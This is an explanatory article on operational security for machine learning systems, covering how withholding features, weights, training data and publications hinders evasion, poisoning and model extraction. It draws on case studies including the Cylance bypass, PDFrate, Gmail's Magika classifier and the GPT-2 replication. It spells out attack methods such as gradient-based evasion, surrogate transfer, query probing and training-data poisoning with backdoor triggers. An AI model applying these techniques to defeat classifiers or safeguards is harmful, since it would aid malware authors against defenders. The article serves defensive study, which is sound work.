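# Operational security for machine learning systems: access limits, encrypted training data and withheld model details

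## What is protected, and what attackers may know

Operational security, originally a military term, means denying adversaries the information and access they would need for an attack. Organisations that build machine learning systems limit who can reach their models and data, encrypt what is sensitive, and withhold details of how the systems work and who built them. The practice is as relevant to a spam filter as to a large language model, although the potential losses differ.

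A malware classifier, the component of an antivirus product that judges whether a program is dangerous, involves most of the things an owner might want to hide. To build one, a company collects many harmless and malicious program files and labels each one. Software turns every file into a list of features, such as its size, the system functions it calls and the strings of text inside it. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until malicious files get high scores and harmless files get low ones. When a customer downloads a new program, the product extracts the same features, scores them with the model, and blocks the file if the score passes a threshold.

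The company could keep nearly all the details of its system secret. It can hide which files it trained on, where it got them and how they were labelled. It can also hide the choice of features, the architecture (the type and layout of the model), the training method and the weights. The same goes for its defences, such as the exact threshold or a second check for files altered to fool the model. It can also decline to name its engineers, because their papers and conference talks may reveal the rest.

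For the developer of a large language model the list is similar, but the training method matters more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses "algorithmic insight" for a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. It contrasts stealing an insight with stealing weights, which gives the thief a working model at once. A thief who has only the insight must still train a model, but can apply the idea to every later model too, given the necessary computing power, data and engineers.

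### Degrees of knowledge

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, have some of the training data, or know which features the model uses.

Definitions of a white-box attacker vary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines one as an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Someone who has the model and its weights but not the data is therefore a grey-box attacker. A looser definition, which counts that person as a white-box attacker, is more useful to a defender, because anyone who holds the model can already calculate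 how a change to an input will affect the output. Few outsiders know that much, but researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system and its defences hold up in the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use.

Malware detection shows why an attacker's partial knowledge of a system matters. Some antivirus products compute the features on the customer's computer and send only those to the company's servers, where the model runs. Anyone who installs the product can therefore study how it builds the features, even without holding the model. In 2021 Kaspersky's machine learning researchers tried this against one of their company's own detectors, a case recorded in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Most of the malware files they altered escaped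 detection, although they had no white-box access.

An attacker with read-only access to the training data cannot poison it but can still use it to prepare a better attack on the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat access to data, source code and parameters as valuable even to an attacker who can modify none of them.

### The attacks, and the secrets that hinder them

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The attacker starts with a malicious file that the classifier scores above the blocking threshold, and looks for an altered version that still does its damage but scores below the threshold. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute which changes to the features lower the score fastest, make a small change in that direction, and repeat. This method suits images well, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker. A program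 is harder to alter, because a careless edit can stop it from running. The edit doesn't have to be subtle. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found one string of text that got malicious files past Cylance's detector when appended to them.

Keeping the weights secret prevents attackers from using them to compute an attack directly, but two other methods remain. Attackers can submit many variants of an input and watch how the verdict changes, or they can train an imitation of the target, called a surrogate model, and develop an attack on it that they hope will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the target. Keeping the features, architecture and training data secret makes a good surrogate harder to build. If the product withholds its scores and reports only "blocked" or "allowed", attackers learn less from each query. If the defences are also secret, attackers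 cannot design around them in advance.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The model may misbehave on all inputs, on a few chosen ones, or only on inputs that carry a trigger pattern the attacker planted (a backdoor). The attacker mainly needs a way into the data, and makers of malware classifiers often train on files that strangers supply. Around 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual surge of reports about one ransomware family. Somebody had used a code-mutating tool to turn one original file into many variants and had submitted them to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Some of the variants would not run but were still counted as members of the family. Submitting them required no knowledge of anyone's model. MITRE classifies the case as poisoning and lists the actor as unknown. A company can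 hinder poisoning by keeping secret which data sources it uses, when it collects from them, and how it filters and labels the data.

Model extraction is the recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. Every answer the model gives can serve as a training example for a copy. The owner cannot keep the answers secret, because they are the product, but can withhold details such as confidence scores. The owner can also hide the architecture and training data, which would give a copyist a head start. An attacker may then use the copy to prepare further attacks. In 2020, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, copied the behaviour of public translation services, then used the copy to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran produce wrong words or vulgar output, or omit sentences.

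Thieves bypass the query interface by copying weights, data or design documents from the organisation's own machines, or by getting an employee to hand them over. Secrets about the model are what they want to steal, so those secrets offer no protection against theft. Thieves are hindered by not knowing where the files are, who can open them and with what credentials. If they reach the files, encryption can still protect the contents, provided the key is stored elsewhere. Stolen weights also give a black-box attacker white-box access, which removes whatever protection secrecy gave against evasion.

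### The ATLAS catalogue

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, has maintained ATLAS since 2020. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), MITRE's guide to choosing security controls for AI, explains that the entries come from attacks observed in the real world and from demonstrations by security researchers and red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission). ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The July 2026 edition has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at successive points of an operation, from reconnaissance to exfiltration (moving protected data out of the organisation without authorisation) and final impact. Techniques are the particular ways of achieving those aims and are grouped under the tactics. The edition also has 37 mitigations,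 which MITRE (2024) describes as security concepts and classes of technology that can keep a technique from succeeding.

MITRE's mitigations include limiting access, encrypting data and withholding information. For stored models and data, MITRE recommends controlling access to internal model registries, limiting which staff can reach production models, and restricting training data to approved users. For models in service, it recommends that operators verify users' identities, authenticate programs that call the model, and monitor queries. MITRE links these controls on models in service to 20 attack techniques and sub-techniques, including training surrogates, which it calls proxy models, and searching by trial and error for inputs that evade a classifier.

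The advice on encryption is a single sentence about encrypting "sensitive data such as AI models". Two entries cover withholding information. The first is about public information on an organisation's technology and structure, including the names of its researchers. The second is about the release of data, algorithms, architectures and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that are used in production or resemble those that are.

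Some measures belong to more than one family. MITRE suggests serving models from the cloud instead of installing them on customers' devices, which both limits access and withholds the weights. It says that computing the features in the cloud as well would prevent grey-box attacks, the kind Kaspersky's researchers used. In another entry, MITRE advises owners of classifiers to withhold confidence scores or reduce their precision.

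MITRE's catalogue has limits as evidence. For each mitigation it links to an attack technique, MITRE briefly explains why the mitigation should hinder the technique but does not measure how much. Of the first 17 case studies, MITRE classes 12 as exercises and five as incidents, so they establish that an attack can work but give much less evidence of how often anyone tries it. MITRE does warn that limiting the number of queries may not stop an attack that needs few of them or runs against an offline model. An attacker can train a surrogate model and craft inputs on private machines, where the target's access controls do not apply. Withholding details is attractive because it aims to leave such an attacker with poor material to work from.

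### RAND's five grades of attacker

The protection a system needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and pairs each grade with a level of defence meant to stop attackers of that grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the grades from an earlier RAND report on model weights. Each grade describes the resources behind a single operation, and the figures for those resources are rough upper limits.

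| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
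| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The grades describe operations, so the same people can fall under more than one grade. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable, and an experienced hacker who launches completely untargeted attacks counts as OC1. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 operations for a few top priorities.

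Insiders, people who could misuse their legitimate access, fit awkwardly on the scale. A disgruntled researcher has nothing like ten professionals or $1 million, and might rank near the bottom by resources alone, but can already open files that an outside gang would spend months trying to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. A company could therefore spend enough to stop a crime syndicate but remain vulnerable to its own staff if all the money went on keeping strangers out of the network.

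"Black-box" describes what an attacker knows at the moment of attack, while a grade describes the resources the attacker has to find out more. A hobbyist facing a well-guarded model will probably remain a black-box attacker, but an intelligence service may be one only temporarily.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Security specialists distinguish three standard concerns. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they should not, integrity fails when someone changes data or makes a system behave against its purpose, and availability fails when legitimate users cannot get service. Vassilev and colleagues classify evasion as an attack on integrity, along with poisoning that makes a model's predictions serve the attacker's purpose. Extraction falls under "privacy", the field's usual heading for leaks about a model as well as leaks of its training data.

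Most operational security protects confidentiality, and RAND's study of algorithmic insights is almost entirely about that. The benefit to integrity is indirect. An attacker who knows less about a classifier should find it harder to fool, but may still find a working trick by luck. Encrypting a training set also doesn't remove malicious samples added beforehand. Confidentiality itself is incomplete, since cryptographic methods can hide data throughout training, but someone who queries the finished model may still recover some of it.

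For integrity, MITRE lists other measures: checksums to detect modified files, digital signatures on code, records of where each dataset came from, screening of training data, and training methods that make a classifier harder to fool. Access control protects both confidentiality and integrity, because permissions can govern who may read a file and who may change it. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had a password on its source code repository, but a misconfiguration let anyone register an account. In 2020 an outside researcher got in and found production credentials and keys to cloud storage that held about 70,000 video samples. This breached confidentiality, but MITRE points out that someone with access to the training data could also have made the deployed model misclassify whatever they chose.

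## How much inside knowledge helps an attacker

An attacker who has a model's weights uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. After training has adjusted the weights to lower the loss, the attacker changes only the input to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss would change if each feature increased slightly. For a small change of a given size, the loss rises fastest when the attacker changes the features in proportion to these rates.

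### Two features and two weights

Suppose a malware detector uses two features, each on a scale that starts at zero. The first, x₁, measures how heavily a program relies on suspicious system functions, and the second, x₂, measures how much scrambled code it contains. The detector computes

f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 10

and blocks the program if the result is above zero. A malicious program with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 scores 12 + 3 − 10 = 5, so the detector blocks it.

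For a malicious program, a simple choice of loss is −f(x), which rises as the score falls. Its gradient is (−4, −3), the weights with their signs reversed, so the attacker should take four units off x₁ for every three off x₂. The gradient has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, so each unit of distance in this direction lowers the score by 5. Moving one unit takes 0.8 off x₁ and 0.6 off x₂. The altered program then scores 8.8 + 1.2 − 10 = 0, which is low enough to get through.

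If the weights are secret, the attacker can train a surrogate on programs collected elsewhere. Suppose the surrogate has weights of 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 3, so it gives more weight to the wrong feature. One unit in the surrogate's direction takes 0.6 off x₁ and 0.8 off x₂. The real score is then 9.6 + 0.6 − 10 = 0.2, and the detector still blocks the program. After 1.05 units, the score is 9.48 + 0.48 − 10 = −0.04, and the program gets through. With the wrong weights, the attacker has to make a change about 5% larger and is somewhat uncertain about when to stop.

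An attacker who doesn't know that x₁ exists is much worse off. They can at best lower x₂ to zero, which removes 3 points and leaves the score at 2, and changing x₂ further won't reduce it.

In a neural network, the gradients differ from one input to the next, so the attacker has to recalculate them after each small step. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes a general version of this procedure. After each step, the algorithm moves the input back within the permitted limits, so that a pixel keeps a valid brightness or a program keeps working. It typically finishes after about a hundred steps. Poisoning can also use gradients, but they are harder to calculate, because the attacker must work out how an altered training sample would change the weights and how the new weights would then change the model's output.

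### PDFrate, with three things to know

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) measured how much each kind of knowledge helped an attacker against a working system, PDFrate. PDFrate was an online research service that judged whether a PDF file was malicious. It used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and reported the percentage of its 1,000 trees that voted "malicious". Its developers had trained it on 10,000 files, half of them malicious, from a collection that other researchers could download. It used 202 features, such as the file's size and the number of fonts, and its documentation described 135 of them.

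Every attacker in the experiment knew the 135 documented features and could alter 68 of them, though they could only increase the values of 33 of those. Šrndić and Laskov varied whether the attacker also had the training data and knew the type of classifier. Attackers without the training data used a substitute set of the same size, with malicious files from VirusTotal and harmless ones from web searches. Attackers who didn't know the classifier type trained a support vector machine, a different kind of model that looks for the widest gap between two classes.

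The researchers tried two attacks. In the mimicry attack, they changed a malicious file to match the feature values of a harmless one as closely as they could. They repeated this with 30 harmless files and submitted only the version that a surrogate classifier on their own machine rated least malicious. The gradient attack followed the gradient of a surrogate support vector machine while staying close to the region where harmless files lie. It needed this type of surrogate because a random forest's score changes in jumps and has no usable gradient. Both attacks changed only parts of the file that PDF readers skip, so the malware kept working.

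The test used 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had originally rated 100% malicious. Attackers who knew only the features lowered the median rating to 42% with mimicry and to about 34% with the gradient attack. Those who also knew the classifier type lowered it to 37% with mimicry, and those who had the training data lowered it to 29% with the gradient attack. Attackers with all three lowered it to 28% with mimicry. If PDFrate had blocked everything rated above 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have got through in every test except mimicry with knowledge of the features alone.

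Complete knowledge therefore gave attackers only about six percentage points more than knowing the features and having a good surrogate. The surrogate, trained on the substitute files, classified only 61% of PDFrate's own training files correctly. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features helps an attacker most, followed by knowing the training data. The first part of that ranking is less certain, because they never tested an attacker who lacked the features and knew of no technique for one to use. Partial secrecy was not enough to stop the attacks, which worked even though a third of the features were unknown to the attackers and another third were beyond their control. This was probably because PDFrate's features were heavily interdependent. For instance, adding text to a file changed its size, which changed the relative positions of other items, so attackers could shift features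 they couldn't alter directly.

Having the training data mattered more for predicting whether an attack would work. A random forest that the attackers trained on the substitute files gave their mimicry files a median rating of 18%, but PDFrate gave the same files a median of 37%. With the original training data, the two medians were 29% and 28%. An attacker with the data could therefore prepare the whole attack in private and be fairly confident of the result.

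The defender's knowledge of the attacker mattered too. PDFrate's developers had proposed training the model on malicious files altered as they expected attackers to alter them. This worked well when the defender had anticipated the right attack, but accuracy on the mimicry files fell below 10% when the defender had prepared for a different one.

### The FAIL experiments

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, tested attackers who knew only some of the features a model used. FAIL stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Instances are the training samples, and leverage is the set of features an attacker can change, which may be smaller than the set the attacker knows about. For example, a malware author may know that a detector uses a program's reputation among other customers but have no easy way to improve that reputation.

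To test evasion, the researchers attacked a neural network that recognised handwritten digits, making 100 attempts in each condition. They hid features from the attacker by cropping a border from the attacker's copies of the images. The attacker trained a surrogate model and prepared the attack on the cropped images, and the researchers restored the border before feeding the altered images to the target network.

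The researchers designed a poisoning attack called StingRay, meant to make a model misclassify one chosen item, such as a malicious app. The attacker takes harmless apps that resemble the malicious one, adds a few of its features to each, and gets them into the training data. Each altered app still looks harmless, so whoever labels the data marks it as harmless, but together these apps can shift the model's decision boundary enough for it to accept the malicious app. The researchers tested the attack on a reconstruction of Drebin, an Android malware detector with 545,333 features, adding at most 425 apps, or about 0.5% of the training set. They also tested it on a neural network that classified small photographs of objects and animals.

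The results below are success rates against the target model. Where the researchers tested several degrees of a handicap, the table gives the range.

| Attacker's handicap | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, Android malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some features unknown | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| Wrong algorithm, settings or architecture | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
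| Some or all training data unknown | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Only some features alterable | 4–80% | 70–78% | 12–32% |

Hiding features hindered evasion and the poisoning of the malware detector more than withholding any other information. Attackers who knew 60% of Drebin's features succeeded 12% of the time, and those who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. Their attacks appeared to work on their own surrogates in 77% to 79% of cases, so they overestimated their chances. Someone trying to evade a detector may discover the error quickly by submitting the file, but a poisoner may have to wait until the owner retrains the model.

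These figures seem to conflict with the PDFrate results, where attackers did well without knowing a third of the features, but the attacks and models were different, and the missing features may not have been equally important. The digit experiment is also an odd test of secrecy, because nobody can hide the fact that an image classifier uses pixels. Suciu and colleagues suggest a more realistic case, in which an attacker doesn't know the camera angle of a self-driving car. They also point out that an attacker can sometimes change a secret feature indirectly or use another feature in its place.

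An attacker's leverage, or how much of the input they can change, limits what they can do even when nothing is secret. Evasion succeeded 4% of the time when the attacker could change only 18% of a digit image, but the rate returned to 80% when they could change 62%. A malware detector that draws on several unrelated sources of information is harder to manipulate, even if its owner publishes the full list of sources, because an attacker who controls one cannot easily control the rest.

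Secrecy did little to protect the photograph classifier from poisoning. Suciu and colleagues attribute this partly to standard neural network designs, which are available to attackers and let them approximate the target closely enough. They disagree with earlier researchers who reported that the choice of architecture didn't matter for evasion and that more than 80% of evasion attacks transferred. The results may differ because the earlier researchers built the attacker's training set with a technique that made the surrogate a closer copy of the target.

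### Why attacks transfer

Demontis and colleagues explain mathematically why an attack prepared on one model works on another. For a small step, the effect on the target is approximately

step length × length of the target's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

In the two-feature example, the step had length 1, the target's gradient had length 5, and the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients was (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 0.96. The score fell by the product of these three numbers, 4.8, from 5 to 0.2. A surrogate whose gradient points in roughly the right direction is therefore nearly as useful to an attacker as the real weights. If the gradients were at right angles, the cosine would be zero and the step would not change the score.

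The length of the target's gradient depends only on the target, so a defender can reduce it without keeping anything secret. One way is to use regularisation, a training technique that discourages large weights. Demontis and colleagues found that it could make classifiers harder to evade and poison.

Attacks may also transfer poorly if the surrogate's loss is erratic. In a very complex surrogate, the loss may rise and fall sharply over short distances, and an attack can exploit a quirk found only in that model. The attack may then fail even against a model of the same type trained on other data. Simpler models tend to have smoother losses and often make better surrogates, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may lose little by choosing one. Attackers can improve their chances further by pushing an input well past the surrogate's decision boundary, though this requires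 a larger change to the input.

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, using classifiers that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. Their black-box attackers could not query the target or see its training data, but they did know its features. The assumption that attackers know the features is common in research on transfer, and it suits images better than malware. Results obtained under it give little idea of how well an attack would work against a product with undisclosed features.

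### Gmail's file-type classifier

The experiments described so far used models that are small and old by present standards. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements on a system in use. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify the type of many attachments, and sent each type to a specialised malware scanner. An attacker who disguised a malicious PDF as another kind of file could therefore send it to a scanner not built to catch it. Google had published Magika with its weights, and Gmail was running the same ones. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they had Gmail's permission.

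With access to the weights, researchers could make Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the files. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, although this required getting past several other checks. They adapted their search from one designed for language models, where access to the weights can also help an attacker defeat safeguards.

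The researchers then looked for something Gmail could keep secret. The simplest option was to retrain the model from a different random starting point and withhold the new weights. An attacker who changed 10 bytes and prepared the attack on one surrogate model succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the weights. Attackers could recover most of the difference by training more surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once. Keeping the architecture secret also made attacks prepared on a single surrogate less successful, but an attacker could train surrogates with a variety of architectures.

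Next, the researchers hid which parts of a file the model reads, a form of feature secrecy. The published Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end, while the private version read from slightly different positions. This made a single surrogate much less useful, but attackers with enough computing power still raised their success rate above 90% by combining up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions. Attackers who could also send test files to the target narrowed down the positions and needed less computing power.

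The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the input with a secret key, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses many rounds. The model learns to classify the scrambled bytes. The attacker may know how this works but not the key. Even with 512 surrogates trained under other keys, an attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Guessing the reading positions had worked because the number of plausible ones was limited, but there are far too many possible keys to cover with surrogates. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Additional rounds made the classifier much less accurate, and Nasr and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on tasks with subtler patterns than file types. The defence also doesn't protect against someone who steals the key along with the weights.

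The paper measures an attacker's effort by the number of bytes changed, which is convenient but imperfect. A malware author may be quite willing to change 1,000 bytes, because nobody reads the file by eye. In the paper's tests, large enough random changes also fooled the protected model.

### Repeated queries

An attacker who lacks inside knowledge can also use the model's own answers instead of a surrogate. In the two-feature example, an attacker who sees exact scores needs three queries to find the slopes. The original program scores 5, raising x₁ by one gives 9, and raising x₂ by one gives 8, so the slopes are 4 and 3. The same method takes 203 queries for a linear model with 202 features. A neural network has different slopes at every input, so the attacker would have to repeat the measurements at each step. For a model with 1,536 inputs, the number of bytes Magika reads, a hundred steps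 would take more than 150,000 queries, so attackers in practice look for methods that need fewer.

If the detector gives no scores, an attacker who has one blocked version of a program and one allowed version can test the midpoint between them, keep the half where the verdict changes, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the gap about a thousandfold but locate only one point on the boundary. In the two-feature example, the attacker would need two such points to work out the boundary's direction, which would take about 20 queries instead of three.

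Attackers can also work without gradients by making random changes to a malicious file, checking that it still works, submitting the variants, and continuing from the one with the lowest score. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) applies black-box querying to a reimplementation of PDFrate and measures the attack's effort by the average number of queries. Šrndić and Laskov point out that the original PDFrate service made this kind of search easier than necessary by returning a percentage when a verdict would have been enough.

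Queries take time, and the model's owner may also notice them, which is a good reason to use a surrogate first. For each mimicry attack on PDFrate, the attackers produced 30 variants of each of 100 files but submitted only the best variant of each file, so PDFrate received 100 files instead of 3,000. But queries reach the real model, with all its secrets in place. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who could query the key-protected model directly succeeded more often than those who relied on surrogates. A model with a secret key therefore still needs query limits and monitoring for suspicious queries.

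### What attackers do in practice

Attacks on machine learning happen outside research. Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found cases of both evasion and poisoning. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares the assumptions in academic research with how organisations use AI. Earlier surveys had found that practitioners were only slightly or moderately worried about such attacks. The 2023 study suggests that they may have had good reason, because organisations give outsiders little access to their models.

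Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and academia, argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". They could not identify an attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). The argument is especially strong for network intrusion detection, where a model looks for signs of attack in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see these systems' weights nor query them, and that the features constrain one another too tightly for an attacker to adjust them freely. On this view, simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

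The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Defenders could easily miss a gradient attack because they can't tell from an altered file how its author chose the alterations. Secrecy may also partly explain the lack of cases, since attackers who cannot get the weights have to use other methods. Nasr and colleagues accept that gradients are rarely the easiest route to an attacker's goal, but regard Gmail as an exception. Disguising malware from an advanced scanner takes considerable skill, whereas anyone could download Magika's weights and calculate how to get a file sent to the wrong scanner.

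### Which secrets cost the attacker most

For malware detectors, the set of features is the best candidate for secrecy. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model, but it is of little use if it ignores the features the target uses. For secrecy to work, the owner has to hide enough of the features, choose ones that the attacker cannot infer or change indirectly, and compute them where the attacker cannot watch. Image classifiers have much less to hide, apart from how the system crops or processes an image.

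Withholding the weights is worthwhile because it forces the attacker to spend effort on surrogates or queries. The amount of effort depends on the model. Imitating Magika took so little compute that researchers could train thousands of versions, which would be infeasible for a large language model. Withholding the training data makes surrogates less accurate and leaves the attacker less sure of success, although substitute data is often easy to collect. In attacks on PDFrate, the type of classifier was the least useful detail to know, and attackers can often guess it or try several. In the digit experiment, though, using the wrong architecture hindered the attacker about as much as lacking the training data.

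A secret key worked better than a secret architecture or secret reading positions in the Gmail tests, and the owner can publish everything else about the method. If the key leaks, the owner can choose another and retrain the model. None of these secrets would have done much to protect the photograph classifier that Suciu and colleagues poisoned. Controlling who could add to the training data would have helped its owner more.

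## Withholding technical details from publication

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what the attacker knew. A real attacker has to gather that information, and the target organisation's publications are an obvious place to start. MITRE therefore advises organisations to withhold technical details and model artefacts. Its advice also covers researchers' names, office locations and department structures, because an outsider may be able to infer from them which methods or datasets a company uses.

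### Where attackers look

MITRE also describes how attackers search for these details. Journal and conference papers often explain a method in enough detail to reimplement it. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, show what a company's staff have worked on recently. Company blogs tend to contain more practical detail, such as which software frameworks the company uses and how customers reach the model. A job advertisement can reveal similar details if it requires experience with a particular framework or type of model. Attackers can also search app stores for products that contain a model, and public code and storage sites for datasets, configuration files and models. Models are easy to search for because common machine learning software saves them under a handful of file extensions.

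Technical details help an attacker build a surrogate model. Many companies take a published architecture and train it on their own data, so an attacker who learns which architecture they chose needs only similar data. Around 2020, researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks tested a model that detects malware communicating with its controllers. They followed a published paper on recognising malicious web addresses, trained their version on data similar to that behind the company's production model, and got similar performance. They then altered samples until the model missed them. As employees, they presumably knew better than an outsider what similar data would look like.

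MITRE grades each technique by how well established it is. It classes searching journals and company blogs as "feasible", and searching preprints and company websites as "demonstrated". Collecting public artefacts has the top grade, "realized", which means that attackers have done it in real incidents. The lower grades for reading papers may mean little, because reading leaves no trace for an investigator to find, whereas a company that hosts its own datasets can record who downloads them.

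### Cylance's malware detector

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers found text that defeated Cylance's antivirus product, which was built around a neural network. The text came from a video game, and the work took about a week, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

The researchers had a copy of the product, as any customer could. They switched on its detailed logging, which showed each file's score from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, scored −852 after they changed one byte. They then started to reverse engineer the code, which Cylance had deliberately made hard to read.

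Patents and public talks helped the researchers find the model in Cylance's product. One of them described the engine as an "ensemble", a group of models, and the researchers found a component called EnsembleReader that loaded the model from a file supplied with the product. Cylance had encrypted the model but left the key in the code. The researchers started testing the model without decrypting it, using a small program they wrote to call the product's own scoring function. The program gave Mimikatz the same score as in the log, and the researchers could then use it to test files in private.

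Cylance's detector used 7,000 features, many of which were difficult to change without breaking a program. Others depended only on whether certain strings of text appeared somewhere in the file. The researchers decrypted the model and found a list of these strings, but Cylance had stored them as hashes, which are numbers computed from the text that are hard to convert back.

The researchers found a way round this through a list of exceptions. Cylance had listed a few dozen families of programs that could override the model's decision, apparently to correct its mistakes, and one entry was named after an online game. The researchers guessed that the company had later retrained the model to recognise the game as harmless, and that the model might now be biased towards the game's text. They bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings and appended them to Mimikatz, whose score rose from −852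 to 999. They reduced the text to 60 KB by hashing the game's strings and comparing them with the list. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. On a larger set of 384 malicious files, it succeeded about 89% of the time when they appended the text more than once.

BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed how serious this was, saying that the bypass was not universal and defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. However, Skylight's researchers had run altered programs on machines protected by the product, and nothing had blocked them. According to a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50% (*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, 2019). Even at that rate the attack would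 be attractive, since it requires no skill beyond adding text to the end of a file.

MITRE's record of the case, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, starts with the talks and patents. In Skylight Cyber's account, these helped only modestly. Without them, the researchers would have had to recognise the model-loading component from the code alone. That would probably have delayed them but not stopped them. The scores, the model, the key and the list of exceptions all came with the product.

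Cylance could have removed the scores from the log. It could also have kept the model on its own servers, although customers would then have needed a connection to get a verdict. It could have kept the contents of its patents secret only by not applying for them, because an inventor gets a patent in exchange for a public description of the invention.

Cylance also repaired its software without relying on secrecy. It made the software check for manipulated features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed those that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough freedom to try something similar. Skylight's researchers withheld the game's name for seven weeks, then revealed that it was Rocket League while,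 they said, the bypass still worked on the home edition. During those seven weeks, anyone who examined the product could have found the same entry in its list of exceptions.

### The replication of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it for impersonation, misleading news, fake social media posts and spam. It published a technical description and a much smaller version, then released larger versions in stages over the following months. Unlike Skylight's researchers, who had a copy of Cylance's model to take apart, outsiders had no copy of the full GPT-2 model and had to rely on what OpenAI and others had published.

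In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2, and they made the weights public. The two researchers who led the project were in their early twenties. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they wanted to show that such work didn't require a wealthy elite laboratory.

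To reproduce OpenAI's model, the group needed a design, training data, code and computing power. They took the design from OpenAI's description. OpenAI had not released the training data but had said that it consisted of web pages linked from Reddit posts that enough users had upvoted. The group assembled a similar collection and cleaned it, for example by removing documents shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). For code, they adapted the public software behind Grover, another large language model. They spent about $50,000 on computing.

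Gokaslan and colleagues observe that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. The strategy gained the company about six months before a full-sized replica appeared, and OpenAI released its own version that November. Withholding the technical description as well would have hindered the Brown group, mainly because they would not have known how to assemble the training data. It might not have prevented a model of similar ability, because GPT-2 was largely an enlarged version of a design that OpenAI had published the year before, and Grover's developers had already trained a model of that size.

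The protection also weakens as computing gets cheaper and software improves. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that, by May 2024, free code could train the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20. That version has about a twelfth as many parameters as the full model. Withholding a model's weights while describing how to make them therefore only delays other people from reproducing the model, and the length of the delay depends on what the training costs them.

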